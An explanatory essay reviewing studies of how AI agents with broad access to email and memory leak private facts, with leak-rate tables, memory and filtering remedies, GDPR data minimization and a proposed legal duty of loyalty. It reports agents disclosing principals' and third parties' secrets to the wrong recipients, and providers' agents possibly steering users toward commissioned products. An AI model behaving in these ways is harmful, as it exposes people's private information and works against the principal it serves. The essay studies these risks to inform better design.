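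A well-informed agent can infer facts that nobody stated. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that an agent with access to many accounts could work out a user's cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated tasks.

A well-informed agent can expose third parties' private information. When a principal chooses to connect her email, the agent can read messages from people who didn't make that choice and have no setting to opt out.

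A well-informed agent can also give its provider power over the principal. If the company knows what she earns, what worries her and when she is too busy to compare prices, it can profile her or steer her toward products on which it earns a commission.

These costs need different protections. A perfect check on outgoing messages would stop the agent from telling her colleagues about the divorce, but the provider would still have all her mail. Running the agent on her own computer would keep the mail from the provider, but the agent could still tell her colleagues.

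### How often models tell the wrong person

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model discloses about ten fictional people. Each person had an average of 147 facts about matters such as money, health, housing and legal trouble, and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms to emergency room staff. For each task, the model saw all of the person's facts and wrote a message to the recipient. An average task needed about 7 of the facts, while about 84 were inappropriate to share.

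To sort the facts, the researchers had GPT-5 judge each one for every task from the viewpoint of three kinds of people, ranging from very private to unconcerned about privacy. They scored only the facts on which all three agreed.

A fact counts as a violation if the model reveals it even once in a task where sharing it is inappropriate. Completeness is the average share of needed facts that the model includes. The table covers five attempts at every task.

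| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Qwen's 69% is the share of facts that leaked at least once in more than 200 messages, not the share of messages that leaked something. But even a small percentage can represent many leaks. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. For a person with 147 facts, 9.6% is about 14 facts, or roughly one new leak for every three messages.

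GPT-4o leaked the least but also left out the most needed facts, which suggests a trade-off between avoiding leaks and completing the task. The trade-off is not strict across models, though. GPT-5 included almost as many needed facts as Qwen and leaked about a third as much, so some models are better at choosing what to share. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because the models were scored against its own judgments.

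Models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and leaked 14.3% of those it didn't need. In other messages, models gave a human resources department a divorce case number and told a landlord about a suspended nursing license.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have similar trouble. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested models as recent as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as agents shared by a team at work. Its 265 scenarios involve decisions such as assigning jobs or discharging a hospital patient, and each can be solved without inappropriate sharing. When a single agent held all the information under strong instructions to protect privacy, Claude Fable 5.1 passed on 40.3% of the inappropriate facts in at least one of three runs, and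 GPT-6 Astra passed on 19.3%. The researchers counted facts in the notes an agent gathered before making its decision, so the final recipient might see fewer.

The leak rate varied widely by type of fact. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. A scheduler needs to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, for example, but not that she has a medical appointment. Sam's divorce is the same kind of detail, because it explains why his sister wants to move the call.

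*PrivacyFlow* (2026) found much the same in multi-step tasks. Most leaks happened on steps that the agent completed successfully while sharing more than the recipients were authorized to know. A principal who checks only whether the call was moved would miss these leaks.

More capable agents are not necessarily better at protecting private information. *Capable but Careless* (2026) introduces AgentCIBench, which tests agents that operate a computer with six personal apps. Of 15 agents, 12 leaked private information in more than half of the scenarios, and several of the most useful agents were among those that leaked the most. The scenarios are deliberately harder than ordinary tasks, so the results are better for comparing agents than for predicting how often one would leak information in everyday use.

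### Secrets that no single record contains

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied inference with MemJoin, a set of 288 fictional cases. In one example, a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment and later mentions the code used to book it. In another session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. No single session reveals that the user is going to counseling there on that date, but by combining the sessions, the agent could infer this and state it while writing a packing list.

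The tasks never required the agents to state the full secret. Agents running a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, still did so in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems they used. With the full history, they did so in 22.9% of cases.

The researchers then replaced the names and identifiers that linked one record to another, and looked at 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. The danger therefore depends on the links between facts as well as the facts. A principal can't avoid this danger by approving each memory as the agent saves it, because the date is harmless until the agent learns what the code means.

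The models in these tests had at most 31 billion parameters. Larger models would probably be better both at connecting the records and at recognizing that they should keep quiet, so the results may not apply to them.

### More memory and other people's secrets

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of harm to a third party. A medical office's assistant stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication, and the assistant copies the first patient's details into its reply.

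To find out whether longer memories make privacy violations more likely, researchers asked agents the same questions repeatedly as the agents processed more of a long record. They counted an answer as a violation only if the same model answered safely without the memory. In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar's office, violation rates rose to between 30% and 50% for systems that searched widely through old records. The rate for a system that kept only recent exchanges often stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the records did not remove the upward trend, so the amount stored seems to matter more than the order.

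The trend is better evidence than the rates, because the researchers picked questions that had already caused trouble in a trial run. They also counted mistakes that aren't privacy violations, such as using an outdated address.

Summaries created another privacy problem. In one case, a system read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance and another £25,000. It stored these private terms without names, as a range for European staff, then used the range to promise a third employee £20,000.

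### The case for broad access

An agent without personal facts can't leak them, but it is also much less useful. Yang and colleagues' small model declined all or part of the request in 53.1% of its answers when it had no history, compared with 5.6% to 10.0% when it had a memory system. With memory, its average helpfulness score rose from 0.94 to between 1.68 and 1.82 out of 3. The share of cases it completed rose much less, from 12.8% to between 13.5% and 20.1%. A principal whose agent knows little about her has to answer more questions, correct more mistakes, or do the task herself.

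Knowing some personal facts also helps an agent protect privacy. The agent can see what is wrong with the message about the divorce only if it knows that the recipients are colleagues and that Sam wrote in confidence. An agent that knew about the divorce but not the relationships would have less reason to leave the divorce out.

Whether a fact is worth holding depends on how much it saves the principal and how bad a leak would be. On a scale where the burden of answering a question is 1, suppose that knowing about the divorce saves the principal 0.54 on a decision, as knowing about the tickets did. If a leak would be 200 times as bad as a question, the agent should use the fact only if doing so adds less than 0.54/200, or 0.27 percentage points, to the chance of a leak. GPT-5's leak rate of 9.6% over 40 tasks is about 0.25% per fact per task, just under the limit. The risk for the divorce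 is probably higher, because models leak relevant details more than irrelevant ones. Knowing about a shellfish allergy could save the principal as much, and hardly anyone would mind if it leaked.

It is therefore better to decide access by the kind of fact than by the account, because permission to read mail covers both the allergy and the divorce. The calculation also shows why principals may allow too much access. If Sam's sister ignores the half of a leak's harm that falls on him, she will accept twice the risk she otherwise would.

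### Limiting memory by audience

Liu proposes labeling every stored fact with its audience, meaning the people who were present when the agent learned it. Software then gives the model a fact only if everyone who will see the current conversation belongs to that audience. The audience for Sam's email is Sam and his sister, so the agent can use it when writing to either of them but not to her colleagues. If the software can't identify the viewers, it provides only public facts.

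This protection doesn't rely on the model's judgment. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) tested the rule on 10,000 synthetic histories. None of the 200,000 contexts it produced contained a forbidden fact, compared with 82% of those from an ordinary search. That result follows from the rule itself, as long as the software identifies people correctly. The rule also improved the search results. The top five contained 97.2% of the permitted evidence, compared with 67.4% for the ordinary search, because forbidden records no longer took up places.

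The rule seems to have no downside on this measure, but the test covered only facts that the audience was already entitled to see. Much of a personal agent's work is telling people things they don't know. If the principal has told only her agent about her allergy, the restaurant isn't entitled to know about it, and the agent can't mention it until she grants permission to share that fact. The same would apply to many of the facts that doctors and loan officers needed in CIMemories. Each grant takes her attention, although one grant could cover every restaurant if the software allowed it.

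The rule also blocks some harmless conversations. If Sam told his sister and his mother about the divorce separately, the agent couldn't use either record in a message to both women. Liu accepts this overblocking because guessing who else knows would bring back the risk of leaks. The rule checks only the recipient, one of Nissenbaum's five parameters, so it could let the agent mention the divorce in a family dinner invitation because everyone invited already knows, even though they might not want to read about it there.

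### What other remedies cost in usefulness

The table shows how several other remedies changed leakage and usefulness. In the rows from Yang and colleagues, the memory system is A-Mem and usefulness is the share of cases completed.

| Remedy | Leakage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the model to protect privacy (Yang and colleagues) | 13.9% to 13.2% | 20.2%, unchanged |
| Mask personal details in the records (Yang and colleagues) | 13.9% to 0% | 20.2% to 5.2% |
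| Show only the best-matching record (Yang and colleagues) | 13.9% to 0% | 20.1% to 13.2% |
| Filter the finished answer (Yang and colleagues) | 13.9% to 0% | 20.1% to 27.8% |
| Filter what GPT-5.6 Sol gathers (Gupta and colleagues) | 24.8% to about 6% | Needed facts gathered: 97.0% to 77.9% |
| Give each team member a separate agent, with Claude Fable 5.1 (Gupta and colleagues) | 40.3% to 11.4% | Correct decisions: 83.3% to 71.1% |

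Changing the prompt is the easiest way to reduce privacy leaks, but the least dependable. With the memory system MemGPT, one such prompt cut disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9% but raised refusals from 10.0% to 18.8%. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that telling GPT-5 to include only the absolute minimum reduced leaks but also made it leave out more of the facts the task needed. Reasoning was more promising in their tests because it reduced leaks from a Qwen model with almost no loss of completeness.

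Filtering finished answers appears to improve both privacy and usefulness, but the filter received information about what each task permitted, which a real agent would have to work out. The gain in completed cases also came mainly from tasks that required the answer to omit personal details. Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead checked records before the model wrote anything. Their monitor caught 97% to 98% of violations, but its other scores imply that about half of its alarms were false. An agent that dropped every flagged record would therefore lose many useful ones.

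An agent can avoid building up a large store of facts by collecting them only when a task needs them, but it often can't tell whether a fact matters until it has looked. It has to open Sam's messages to learn that he leaves on Friday, and may read about the divorce in the process. It also has to store some facts before any task needs them. If it looks for promises only after canceling something, it will find a promise not to cancel too late. A reasonable compromise is to store commitments and search for most other facts when a task needs them.

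Running the model locally, on the principal's own device, mainly protects her privacy from the provider. A device can usually run only a smaller model, which may be worse at deciding what to share. Gupta and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to respect contextual integrity. It disclosed 76.2% of the facts that were inappropriate to share, compared with 24.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and gathered fewer of the facts it needed. A model like that would give the principal more privacy from the provider but less from everyone her agent writes to. Having the small model choose which facts to pass to a larger one wouldn't help much, because the choice would still depend on the small model's judgment.

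Deleting facts limits future leaks but can't undo earlier disclosures. Deleting them by age would make an agent more like the short-memory system that did best in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests. But it would remove a two-year-old promise along with two-year-old gossip, so expiry dates should depend on the kind of fact. Even then, many current memory systems can't reliably delete a fact and everything they have inferred from it.

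### Data minimization in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Lawyers call this data minimization. For example, a pizza shop needs a customer's address to deliver a pizza, but it doesn't need to know her religion. The GDPR also requires organizations to collect data for specified, explicit purposes, because nobody can judge what data is necessary without knowing its purpose.

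This rule is hard to apply to an open-ended assistant, because its purpose is to help with whatever the principal asks next. If "helping her" counts as a specified purpose, almost any fact could be necessary, so minimization excludes very little. If every errand is a separate purpose, the provider can use her mail to arrange Thursday's dinner but may have no basis for remembering her promise to Sam until the next dinner. Her consent doesn't solve this, because minimization applies even to data a person has agreed to share.

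In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case between the privacy campaigner Max Schrems and Meta, that data minimization prevents a social network from using all the personal data it has gathered for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. A court might allow an assistant more leeway, since the user has asked for its help, but limits by time and type would still suit an assistant. It could keep a record of a promise until the principal fulfills it, and of a travel booking until the trip is over. The GDPR's requirement that data be "adequate" also gives some support to broader access, because an agent that books a seafood restaurant without knowing about the principal's allergy arguably has too little data for its purpose.

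The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so it doesn't apply to Sam's sister keeping his email. The exemption doesn't cover a company that processes the email for her, so Sam may have rights over what the company holds about him. To use them, he would first have to find out which agent his sister uses.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the US Congress to limit agents to the data and access necessary to complete a user's instruction. They observe that people routinely give agents far more access than any single task requires. Their rule would be easy to apply to a specific instruction such as "renew my parking permit," but hard to apply to a vague one such as "sort out dinner."

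### What people say they would delegate

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about everyday tasks they might give to an AI agent. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. The table shows six of the areas. Delegation scores range from 0 (the AI should do none of the task) to 4 (the AI should do all of it).

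| Area | Delegation wanted (0 to 4) | Privacy concern (1 to 5) | Median monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 1.51 | 3.32 | $2 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 3.32 | $5 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 3.16 | $5 |
| Workplace | 1.96 | 3.09 | $8.99 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | 2.46 | $5 |
| Learning | 2.26 | 2.34 | $5 |

People worried equally about privacy in finance and mental health but wanted to delegate considerably more in finance. Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest delegation scores. In communication, 25.3% of responses were in favor of giving the AI the entire task, the highest share of any area. Yet an agent is most likely to tell the wrong person something when it sends messages.

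After adjusting for trust, expected savings and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found no association between privacy concern and willingness to delegate. A one-point increase in trust was associated with a 0.47-point increase in how much people wanted to delegate, compared with 0.003 points for privacy concern. Privacy may still matter to people, because if privacy fears make them trust an agent less, adjusting for trust removes part of the effect that the survey was meant to find.

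The survey also can't show how much people would pay for privacy. Respondents rated their concern and said how many dollars they would pay in separate questions, and were not offered more privacy for more money. Median offers were $10 for a one-time purchase and $5 a month, and about three in ten responses were zero. Among people willing to make a one-time payment, those with greater privacy concerns offered slightly more, perhaps because sensitive tasks are also valuable. A better test would offer two agents at various prices, one that reads all the user's mail and another that reads none but asks more questions.

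The respondents already used AI, most of them liked it, and the tasks were hypothetical. People who had experienced a leak might answer differently.

### Whose interests the agent serves

An agent that shares nothing with outsiders can still use what it knows against its principal if its provider profits from doing so. Genasci Smith and colleagues' main example is Amazon. Its "Buy for Me" agent buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app, and its newer Alexa for Shopping draws on a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon has an incentive to keep shoppers in the app, record what they buy from competitors, and favor its advertising partners. Users can't see how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

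This argument is about incentives, and the brief doesn't measure whether any agent steers its users. Someone with access to the agent could test for steering by offering it two equally good hotels, changing only which one pays the provider a commission, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty of loyalty like the one lawyers owe their clients. It would fall on the companies that develop and operate agents, because software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay damages. The duty would have at least four parts:

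- Companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
- Their agents could not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- Companies would use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
- Agents would need the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

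They think disclosure alone would be too weak because users may never see the options an agent rejected. They expect courts would not impose the duty under existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They therefore want Congress to create the duty by statute, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance.

A duty of loyalty would sacrifice less usefulness than most of the other remedies, because the agent could keep what it knows about the principal, provided the company used it for the principal. However, companies would need consent to train new models on users' corrections, and the consent rule would add questions for users to answer. The duty also wouldn't stop an honest provider's agent from telling the principal's colleagues about a divorce.

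Enforcement would be difficult because a user who pays $30 too much for a hotel probably won't notice and has little reason to sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. But a company can report only the steering it detects, so regulators would also need to run tests like the one with the two hotels.
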